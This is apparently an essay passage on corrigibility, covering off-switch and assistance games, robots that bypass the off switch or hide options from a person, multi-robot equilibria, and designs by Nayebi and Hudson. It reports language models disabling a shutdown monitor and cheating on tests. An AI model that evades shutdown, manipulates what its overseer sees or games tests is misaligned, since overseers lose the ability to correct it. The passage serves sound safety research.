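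However, evidence can't always separate a true hypothesis from a false one. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person's behaviour depends on β × Q, which equals (−β) × (−Q). Someone who wants the oak and reliably protects it therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates the oak and reliably fails to get rid of it. Watching a person for a lifetime won't change the odds between these two hypotheses, so the fully updated robot keeps the relative odds from its prior. Designers can rule out negative values of β, but less absurd versions of the problem remain. For example, Alexander asks whether rewriting an article several times while cursing at the keyboard reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles.

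Russell also argues that a small error would do little harm. If the prior excludes the true reward function but includes one that yields 99.9% of the same value when maximised, people would still do far better than by their own efforts. Alexander had written that the argument applies even if the AI's final reward function differs from the true one by only 0.1%. He is right that the robot would still refuse to be switched off, but in the case Russell describes, the refusal would be good for people. However, Russell measures the error by how much value is lost, and leaving a single item out of the prior can still cause the loss of nearly all the value, as in the oak example.

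Yudkowsky thinks we should expect errors of that kind. He says that if a robot starts with any rule anybody knows how to state, and updates it until further evidence isn't worth gathering, the resulting average will be far from what people value, and maximising it would destroy everything they value. Shah calls it quite a strong claim that nobody can write even a reasonable prior. Neither of them proves his position, and the garden example, with its three options, can't show which of them is right.

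*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives a different reason for doubting the prior. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. If some of her values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them against each other, she has no true utility function for the robot to find, and adding more functions to the prior won't help. This is a gap in the argument that the robot's hypotheses include the truth. It doesn't show that the robot would do harm, since a function that gets the important things right might be good enough. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes a similar point about a household robot, which needn't find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

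Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone knows how to give a modern AI system a goal of this sort. He thinks designers can train a system towards a simple target in an environment they fully understand, but can't direct it at things in the wider world. Russell replies that this is a problem for deep learning, which future systems may combine with more programmable methods such as search. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, which combines a neural network with search, partly supports Russell's reply. But its reward counts correct blocks in a world that its programmers defined completely, so it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's doubt.

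### Corrigibility as a way to avoid needing the right prior

Blaming the prior defends the mathematics of assistance games, but many researchers wanted corrigibility so that they could correct a system that has the wrong idea of what people value. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a promising alternative to encoding all of human morality. If a robot is correctable only when its prior is good, designers still have to give it a good prior about what people value, which is the problem corrigibility was supposed to let them postpone.

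Yudkowsky distinguishes a sovereign, an AI so well aligned that nobody needs to stop it, from a corrigible AI, which people can stop when it goes wrong. He accepts that a perfect rule for learning human preferences would produce a sovereign. But if the programmers left out one line of the rule, the AI wouldn't let them put it back.

Russell thinks this undervalues the progress. People can write a procedure that finds the square root of a trillion-digit number and prove it correct, even though nobody could guess the answer. In the same way, he argues, a method for learning preferences is easier to get right than a complete list of them. Yudkowsky agrees that such a method is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but says that this helps with building a sovereign and not with shutdown. The analogy also has an important weakness, because anyone can check a square root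 by multiplying it by itself, but there is no comparable check for a robot's conclusion about what people value.

A more modest hope is that the prior only has to be good enough for the robots that exist at the time. According to Rohin Shah, *Human Compatible* calls for work across AI, cognitive science, psychology and neuroscience on how behaviour arises from preferences. If this research keeps pace with AI, each generation of robots could have a prior suited to its abilities. This is plausible for weak robots that can't stop people from replacing them. But somebody has to install each new prior, and a robot that is certain of its old one has a reason to prevent this. So the plan needs either robots that can't resist or robots with a reason to defer that doesn't come from the old prior.

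One possible reason for the robot to accept correction is that the person wants it to stop when told. Suppose the gardening robot learns that its owner would mind being disobeyed, and that this would lower the value to her by 0.4. Staying on against her orders is then worth 0.55 instead of 0.95, so the robot hands over control. Further learning doesn't remove this reason, since it makes the robot surer that she minds. Unlike her preference for a lawn, this wish applies to every project the robot might have. It could also be easier to learn, because people state it outright and act on it constantly. But the reward functions have to include the wish, and the robot still weighs it against everything else. If the robot thought its garden was worth 2 to her instead of 1, a loss of 0.4 would no longer be enough to make it stop.

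## Robots and people who know different things

The off-switch theorem assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. But an assistant that has just written a program or read a thousand files often knows things its owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. The rules are otherwise the same as in the off-switch game, and the person makes the best possible use of what she has seen.

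Suppose first that only the robot has private information. It is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.4 and −8 with probability 0.6. The robot knows which, but the person knows only the odds. If the robot always waited for her approval, she would learn nothing from its waiting, and she would switch it off because the action is worth −0.8 on average. But the robot can wait when the action is good and switch itself off when it is bad. If she knows that it follows this rule, she can infer from its waiting that the action is good. She approves it, and the average payoff is 4.

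The robot would earn 4 whether it waited for her approval or carried out good actions without asking, so it neither gains nor loses by waiting. If she didn't know the rule, she would press the switch, and the robot would have a reason to bypass her.

### The file deletion game

Garber and colleagues' main example is a game in which both players have private information. A person asks a robot to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the robot knows whether its code is legacy, which works only on 1.0, or modern, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

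| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

If the robot always waits, the person decides knowing only her operating system version. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

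The robot does better if it runs legacy code immediately and waits for the person only when the code is modern. She makes the same choices as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies has as high an average payoff. So even though this person is perfectly rational, the best robot for her bypasses her off switch half the time.

It does so because her choices are wrong for legacy code. She would stop it on 1.0, where it works, and run it on 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, and running it without asking is worth 1. The robot could avoid bypassing her by switching itself off whenever the code is legacy, but the average payoff would then be 1.25. (This last figure is not in the paper.)

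If the payoffs in the table are right, the person is better off with the robot that bypasses her. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 really deletes the wrong files, a loss of 20, and she knows this but the robot doesn't. She would stop a robot that always waited, and her payoff would be 0. With the robot that runs legacy code at once, she would lose 3 on average.

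### When deference survives

Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observation tells us nothing more about the situation once we know what the person has seen, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot always waits. This holds even if she doesn't know the whole situation or what the robot saw. If instead her observation adds nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits.

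Communication can bring about either condition. If the robot has enough different messages to report everything it has seen, it can always wait. In the file deletion game, it only needs to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The human then runs the code exactly when it works, for an average payoff of 2. If she instead tells the robot which operating system she has, it can also average 2 without ever waiting. When both can report everything, maximising the payoff gives the robot no reason to prefer one arrangement to the other, so the designers have to choose.

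### More information, less deference

Between these extremes, better information never lowers the payoff that the best pair of strategies can achieve. But it can make the robot defer to the person less, even when she is the one who receives it. Garber and colleagues show this using a version of the game with three operating systems and two types of code, where all six combinations are equally likely.

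| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person sees only the first digit of the version number. She stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1, where it does harm on average, and lets it run on 2.0. The robot waits with both types, and the average payoff is 1.

If she sees the full version number, she can let the code run on 1.1 as well. The robot now asks her about type B but runs type A without asking, and the average payoff rises to 1.33. Her new choices are right for type B, since she stops only the combination worth −5. But she would stop type A on 1.0, where it is worth 1, and let it run on 1.1, where it loses 2. If the robot still had to ask about both types, the average payoff would rise only to 1.17.

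Garber and colleagues explain such results by looking at which sets of cases the two players can single out. Before the human knew the full version number, the players had no way to avoid the case worth −5 while still running the code in all the others. New information lets them single out new sets of cases, and they switch to the best of these. Doing so may require the robot to wait more or less often than before.

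When the robot waits, the person can also learn something about the code. In the first game, for example, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But the robot's reason for bypassing her doesn't depend on such inferences. In both games, she would make the same choices if she ignored what the waiting implied, and the robot would still run some code without asking.

Keeping the robot ignorant can backfire too. In another of the paper's examples, a robot offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The robot's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, for few, some and many bugs respectively.

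A robot that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks the programmer when there are few or some. When there are many, it goes ahead without asking, because either kind of programmer would want it to. A robot that can't tell "some" from "many" goes ahead in both cases, so it bypasses the programmer two times out of three instead of one time out of three, and the average payoff falls from 1.83 to 1.67.

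Limited communication can have the same effect as better information. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the robot more messages makes it wait less often in some games, and that giving the person fewer messages does so in others. In an example that is not from the paper, the robot has code of type X, Y or Z, the person has one of four computers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

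| Computer | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| 2 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | +3 |
| 4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

Without messages, the robot does best by always waiting. The person lets the code run only on computer 4, and the average payoff is 1. If the robot can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell her whether the code is X or Y, because mistakes with those types lower the payoff a lot. It runs Z without asking, and the average payoff rises to 1.58. It could still wait every time by using one message for both Y and Z, but she would be less sure which type the code was, and the average payoff would be 1.50. With a third message, the robot can name every type, so it goes back to always waiting, and the average payoff is 1.92.

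Giving this robot two messages would make it both more useful and less deferential. Requiring it to wait anyway would lower the payoff by only 0.08, but in the file deletion game, even the best strategy that never bypasses the person lowers the payoff by 0.5. These examples show that such situations can arise, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they do in practice.

### Limiting what the person sees

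A robot can leave a decision to a person and still influence it through what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a robot that shares her goals might show her less than it could. First, it may know something that it has no other way to tell her. If she is installing one of ten versions of a software package, and only the robot knows which ones will work with her system, it can hide the incompatible versions. Second, it may want to learn what she prefers. If she is choosing between two computers of the same kind, the robot can make one look like a different kind and see which she picks. Third, it may want to make her choice easier. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0, the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and her β is 1. If she sees the exact values, she earns 3.86 on average.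 If she sees only which setting is better, she values the better one at 4 and earns 3.93 on average, because under the Boltzmann rule she makes most of her mistakes when the options are close in value.

The first reason disappears if the robot can tell her what it knows, and the second disappears if both can send messages. Emmons and colleagues prove this for messages that take no effort and that the other player always understands. They expect the problem to remain in practice, even for assistants that can send text, because reading takes time and people sometimes misunderstand.

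These robots would score well on a measure that counts only how often the person makes the final choice. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose among five products, and the robot could hide some of them. When she chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding as many as it could, which amounted to choosing for her. Under the stricter 2015 definition of corrigibility, an agent should not deceive its programmers. Showing someone a choice that doesn't exist seems to violate this, even if it's for their benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they limit what is shown and let users override those limits.

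### Several robots and one overseer

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether robots that would each defer on their own still defer when they work alongside each other. The robots all choose at the same time, and the person then decides for those that waited. She knows the true payoffs but follows the Boltzmann rule, so she makes mistakes. The robots all receive the same payoff but may have different beliefs about it.

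The paper first derives a simple condition for a single robot. If its belief about the value of its action is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ β × σ² / 2.

(The β used here is the reciprocal of the paper's.) If the variance and β are both 1, the robot waits when the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the paper's main example, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. Let u₁ and u₂ be what each campaign earns if it runs alone. If both run, they split a fixed budget and together earn 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each robot's belief about its own campaign has a mean of 0.48, and its belief about the other's has a mean of −0.48. The variances and β are all 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each robot would wait if the other were switched off.

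The table gives the average payoff that each robot expects, with robot 1's estimate first.

| | Robot 2 launches | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Robot 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both robots wait, robot 1 expects to gain 0.02 by launching instead. Robot 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too, and robot 1 has no reason to return to waiting. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices that neither robot would change alone. Yet each robot expects a higher payoff if both wait than if both launch.

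If a robot waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which the robot expects to lose money. Agrawal and colleagues show that the robot's choice depends on its marginal contribution, which is how much its action adds if the other robot acts. For robot 1, this is 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, robot 1 waits only if the mean is at most 0.16, so it launches. Less is at stake in this decision than if robot 2 were off, so the manager makes more mistakes.

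The problem doesn't depend on the means of 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5. By the same formula, both robots launching is still an equilibrium if the means are 0.35 and −0.35.

If the payoffs add up, so that two campaigns together earn u₁ + u₂, each robot's marginal contribution is the value of its own campaign, whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that robots that defer individually then also defer together, and the result extends to any number of robots. They call this case "knife-edge" because any departure from addition can break the guarantee. For example, a robot whose mean is 0.4 waits when alone. If running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15, its marginal contribution has a mean of 0.55, and it stops waiting when the other robot acts. A robot whose mean is 0.2 would still wait, so a small departure affects only robots that were already close to the limit. Agrawal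 and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining payoffs but plot it for only one.

The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she made none, she would always pick the best option left to her, so each robot would do at least as well by waiting as by launching, whatever the other robot did. In the file deletion game, by contrast, the person reasons perfectly, and the robot bypasses her because she lacks information.

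In the advertising example, a modest penalty of 0.1 for launching without the manager's approval would make waiting each robot's best choice, whatever the other robot did. Nayebi instead ranks deference strictly above the task.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* considers robots whose interests may conflict. In one of its games, a robot defends a computer network against an attacker that doesn't know the defender has a human adviser. As in the original off-switch game, a defender that is unsure of the payoffs has a reason to ask the adviser if the adviser is perfectly rational and shares its goals, but not if the adviser chooses at random.

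In another of the paper's games, both robots can ask for supervision, and they are unsure what kind of game they are playing. Each robot may have one best action regardless of what the other does, or its best action may depend on the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some beliefs about which kind of game it is, a robot becomes less inclined to ask for supervision as the human becomes more rational, so better human judgement can make the pair harder to supervise. The paper finds this by computing equilibria and doesn't explain it.

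## A robot built to put deference first

A robot in an assistance game defers when it expects deferring to bring the person more reward. Two recent designs instead make deference part of the robot's objective, so that deference doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain about her reward. Nayebi ranks deference above the task, and Hudson changes the task's reward so that the robot gains nothing by refusing correction.

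### Five ranked utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues and lets the robot send a message along with its move. The robot can wait for approval, act at once or switch itself off. Five separate utilities score what it does, in order of priority:

1. Deference is +1 if the robot waits, and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
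2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and falls to −1 if the robot has certainly disabled it.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the robot says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is 0 if the robot leaves a chosen set of other things unchanged, such as the power supply, and falls to −1 as it changes them.
5. The task utility is what the outcome is worth to the person, between −B and B.

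The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order. The weights must also be far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the rest:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B × α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + B × α₅,

α₄ > 2B × α₅ / c,

where c is the size of the smallest side effect that the fourth utility can register.

If B is 10 and c is 1, so that a side effect counts fully or not at all, weights of 60, 40, 30, 25 and 1 meet all three conditions. Suppose the robot is considering the earlier action, worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −8 otherwise, and the person errs 10% of the time. In the ordinary off-switch game, the robot bypasses her because acting is worth 9.1 and waiting 8.51. The table assumes that the off switch is the only item on the low-impact list.

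| Utility | Weight | Wait | Act at once | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 60 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Switch access | 40 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Low impact | 25 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Task | 1 | 8.51 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 98.51 | −85.9 | −30 |

The ranked robot waits, which lowers the person's average payoff by 0.59. Nayebi's first theorem is that under the three conditions, an optimal robot always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. This holds regardless of what the robot and the person know or how often the person errs, so the robot would wait for a toddler just as it would for an expert. In the file deletion game, it would report the type of code and then wait, which earns the maximum of 2.

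The robot prefers waiting to acting because waiting raises the weighted deference score by 120, while the other utilities can together lower the total by at most 105. Once it has waited, the rules of this game make it switch off if the person says so.

The proof also assumes that the robot can always find a truthful message that keeps the low-impact score at zero. As defined, this score seems to include side effects of actions the person has approved. With the weights above, an approved action with a side effect would lower the robot's total score by 25 and raise it by at most 10, so the robot would score higher by saying something true that made her refuse.

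Nayebi argues for separate utilities by proving that no single reward function can meet all the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a number more than twice as large as any genuine reward, and an agent that maximises its reward will do so. But a weighted sum of five utilities is also a single number, so the same argument would apply if the robot could overwrite that sum.

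### Errors and later rounds

A real robot would have to learn these utilities from data. Nayebi allows for a model error, the most by which the learned total can differ from the intended one, and a planning error, the amount by which the robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The chance that it fails to wait, lies or causes a side effect in a single round is then at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

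where the Δs are the safety margins that the weights leave. In the example the margins are 15, 15 and 5, so the second bracket is 1/3. With a planning error of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the chance of failure is at most 10%. But if the learned deference score can be wrong by 0.01, its weight of 60 turns that into a model error of 0.6, and the bound rises to 83%.

The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation. A neural network can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare situations, and shutdown orders are likely to be rare.

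With many rounds, the robot might gain enough later to make up for failing to wait now. The theorem rules this out by requiring each margin to exceed

2γ / (1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B × α₅),

where γ is the discount factor. Larger weights raise the margins but also raise this threshold. Nayebi's appendix says that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3, when c is 1, and suggests clipping the rewards for more patient robots. But that figure comes from raising one weight at a time. Because the weights are ranked, raising one means raising those above it too, and all the conditions can hold together only if γ is below 1/11. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Such a robot values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now, so it would be little use for a long task.

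The bound on failure over the whole game also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. Late failures barely reduce a heavily discounted total, so keeping the planning error small only weakly limits how likely they are. If γ is 0.05, this factor is 421 after only three rounds.

The paper separately models gradual loss of control on a scale from 0 to 1 and bounds that loss for a robot that never fails in the ways listed above. Over ten rounds, the bound still allows a 96% chance of losing more than nine tenths of control.

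To meet the requirement about sub-agents, the robot copies its five utilities into any agent it creates. An attacker could overwrite these utilities, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate the rules.

The one-round theorem is therefore much stronger than the multi-round one. Even if the multi-round guarantee held for patient robots, it would describe a robot that asks for approval before every action, like the household robot that Freedman and Gleave considered practically useless.

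### Corrigible but not beneficial

Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the person implies the other. Suppose an action is worth −2 to her, having the robot off is worth −1, and she approves everything. A corrigible robot truthfully proposes the action, waits for her approval and carries it out, so she loses 2 when she would have lost only 1 with the robot off. Now suppose another action is always worth 0.5 and having the robot off is worth 0. A robot that disables its off switch and takes this action without telling her leaves her better off, but it is not corrigible.

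In the first case the harm comes from careless oversight, so Nayebi adds two assumptions from Carey and Everitt. The first is that the person stops the robot whenever, as far as she can tell, its action is worth less than being off. The second is that being off does no harm on average. Under these assumptions, the ranked robot's expected task utility in one round is at least zero.

The corresponding result for many rounds covers almost no cases. It holds only if the task utility in every safe round equals B, its largest possible value, and even then it allows no error.

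In an assistance game, the robot waits only when it expects waiting to help the person. If its model is wrong, she can lose both the ability to correct it and the benefit of its help. A robot that ranks deference first keeps waiting when its model of the task is wrong, but whether this helps her depends on how well she judges its proposals.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's transformation takes a goal that somebody has already chosen and alters it so that the agent accepts updates, including shutdown:

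1. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an official channel. Refusing is free.
2. For each action, the designers have the agent estimate the total reward it would get under the original goal if it refused updates and kept pursuing that goal.
3. The agent receives this estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts or refuses updates. It cares about nothing beyond this immediate reward.
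4. It receives a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. Its route passes a desk where staff shut it down nine times out of ten. It could first cut the desk's radio link, but the delay would reduce its reward by 1.

| What the robot does | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal, with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there, refuses updates | 10 | 10 |
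| Goes straight there, accepts updates | 1 | 11 |
| Cuts the link first, refuses updates | 9 | 9 |
| Cuts the link first, accepts updates | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight to its destination and refuses to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would cut the shutdown link. Because it can refuse without penalty, cutting the link would waste effort, and the bonus for accepting shutdown then makes accepting better than refusing.

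Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update. Unlike the 2015 definition, this doesn't cover honesty or helping programmers find mistakes. Hudson also proves that, until someone requests an update, the agent earns as much by the original goal's standard as it would have without the change. These results assume that the original goal doesn't value its own survival and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption may fail if people treat an agent differently once they know its goal, but Hudson expects this to favour the corrigible agent.

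The method has no performance penalty, but it has two other drawbacks. Designers have to give the agent a working way to refuse updates, which it will use if it learns the bonus wrongly. The agent also plans as though no update will take effect, as it does under utility indifference, so a robot on a ladder has no reason to avoid positions in which a shutdown would make it fall. Hudson suggests putting such concerns into the original goal, but a penalty for that fall would not affect an estimate that assumes the robot refuses to shut down. Designers would have to reward the robot for staying in positions where a shutdown would be safe.

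An extension of the method penalises every action that creates an incorrigible sub-agent. This requires a list of those actions, and Hudson doesn't try to give a complete list.

In the grid experiment described earlier, the shutdown order came nine times out of ten. Agents with the transformed goal shut down on order in 89% of runs in one version and 92% in the other, so they accepted nearly every order. When no order could come through the official channel, they always reached the goal.

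Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time if their stated goal was to pass, and 1% of the time if the prompt described the transformed goal. The transformed goal made them easier to stop, but they cheated in about nine cases out of ten under either goal. Because only the prompt changed, the experiment doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

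Hudson notes that language-model agents have acted to avoid shutdown in other tests. But these results don't test assistance games, because the models weren't built to estimate a person's reward and treat her orders as evidence about it.

### What the designers still have to get right

Both designs can withstand the sign error that made Carey's robot fail. Suppose the error is in the ranked robot's task utility, so that it expects 28 from carrying on when the person wants it to stop. It still waits for her, provided the designers chose the weights for a B of at least 54, the highest value the faulty formula can give. A designer who looked only at the intended payoffs, which run from −50 to 2, might have chosen 50. With Hudson's transformation, the faulty robot expects the same 28 whether it accepts or refuses a shutdown, so the bonus determines its choice. It would still take a detour around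 the button if the detour earned it slightly more.

Both designs fail if the part that handles deference has the wrong sign. If the first utility has the wrong sign, the ranked robot has a strong incentive not to wait, and if Hudson's bonus is negative, the agent refuses every update. The designers have moved the critical assumption into the part that handles deference, where it may or may not be easier to get right.

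Deference itself is probably easier to specify and test than a good prior. A good prior has to include whatever people might care about, such as the oak in the garden example. A designer can define waiting and a working switch without knowing about the oak. People can also test whether a robot waits and stops, but they can't observe whether its prior has left something out.

The ranked robot's other safety utilities are harder to specify. Its low-impact score covers only what is on the list, and a designer who left the oak out of a prior could easily leave it off the list too. The owner could still refuse the plan, but only if she realised it threatened the tree. Nayebi acknowledges that the proposed measures of truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that agents working for hours would need richer data.

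Hudson's method needs accurate reward estimates and a correct definition of the official channels, but it doesn't need a list of what people value. Somebody also has to decide who may use those channels. Hudson warns that people could use them to turn an agent from a goal that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests.

### Deference as a preference or a by-product

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compares the two approaches in an essay on Arbital. A robot has to deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants it at home and a 40% chance that she wants it at the office. It adopts the more likely goal and heads for her home, passing the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she sees the robot, she may redirect it to the office. Delivery there is worth nothing under its current goal, so it values avoiding her at 1 and meeting her at 0.6,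 and would take a long detour to avoid correction.

One fix is for the robot to treat her preference as a fact it has yet to discover, and to take into account what it will learn later. Meeting her is then worth 1 and avoiding her is worth 0.6, so the robot seeks her out. This is the assistance-game approach, where deference is a by-product of uncertainty about the reward. The other fix is for the robot to learn how she wants it to behave, as well as where she wants the item. If asked, she would say that the robot should not avoid her to escape correction, so it does not avoid her.

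Christiano considers both repairs viable. He finds the first more intuitively appealing, and the second more ad hoc but much easier to adapt to systems that have limited memory and can only approximate Bayesian reasoning.

Christiano (2017), in a post titled *Corrigibility*, describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off because she prefers that, not because her order is new evidence about her long-term values. He argues that a robot without an accurate model of everything else people want can still predict that they want it to stop when they press the button, and that more capable systems should predict this better. If an agent instead accepts correction only because it shares her long-term values, a slight difference between its values and hers could make them adversaries. He thinks this could also happen in assistance games, because the model the robot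 uses to infer her values will inevitably contain errors.

Christiano also thinks that a roughly corrigible agent would help to improve itself, because even if it knows the human's preferences only approximately, it knows that she would like the approximation to get better. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, and worries that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than people might develop unforeseen behaviour once it became more intelligent. Christiano disagrees, but accepts that learned corrigibility can fail as any learned behaviour can, so it does not adequately protect against failures of learning.

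Deference as a by-product has advantages over a rule or a trained preference. It explains why correction is worth accepting, because the person knows something about her own reward that the robot doesn't, and the robot can learn some of it from her order. Designers don't need to write a rule for shutdown or decide in advance which orders count as corrections. The robot also defers more or less depending on the stakes and how reliable the person is.

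Such a robot can also learn more from a correction than the order contains, as the Minecraft assistant did with the wall that was too high. A robot that stops only because a rule requires it to learns nothing about what it was doing wrong.

The two routes are compatible. Nayebi's task utility could be the reward in an assistance game, and Hudson's transformation works on nearly any goal. Applied to the robot gardener, Hudson's transformation would give the robot 0.95 for its plan to stay on and learn, whether or not it accepted a shutdown. The bonus would then make it accept, so the owner could save her oak. But the gardener would also shut down if the owner hit the switch by accident, and an owner who wanted a pond would then get 0.6 instead of 0.95.
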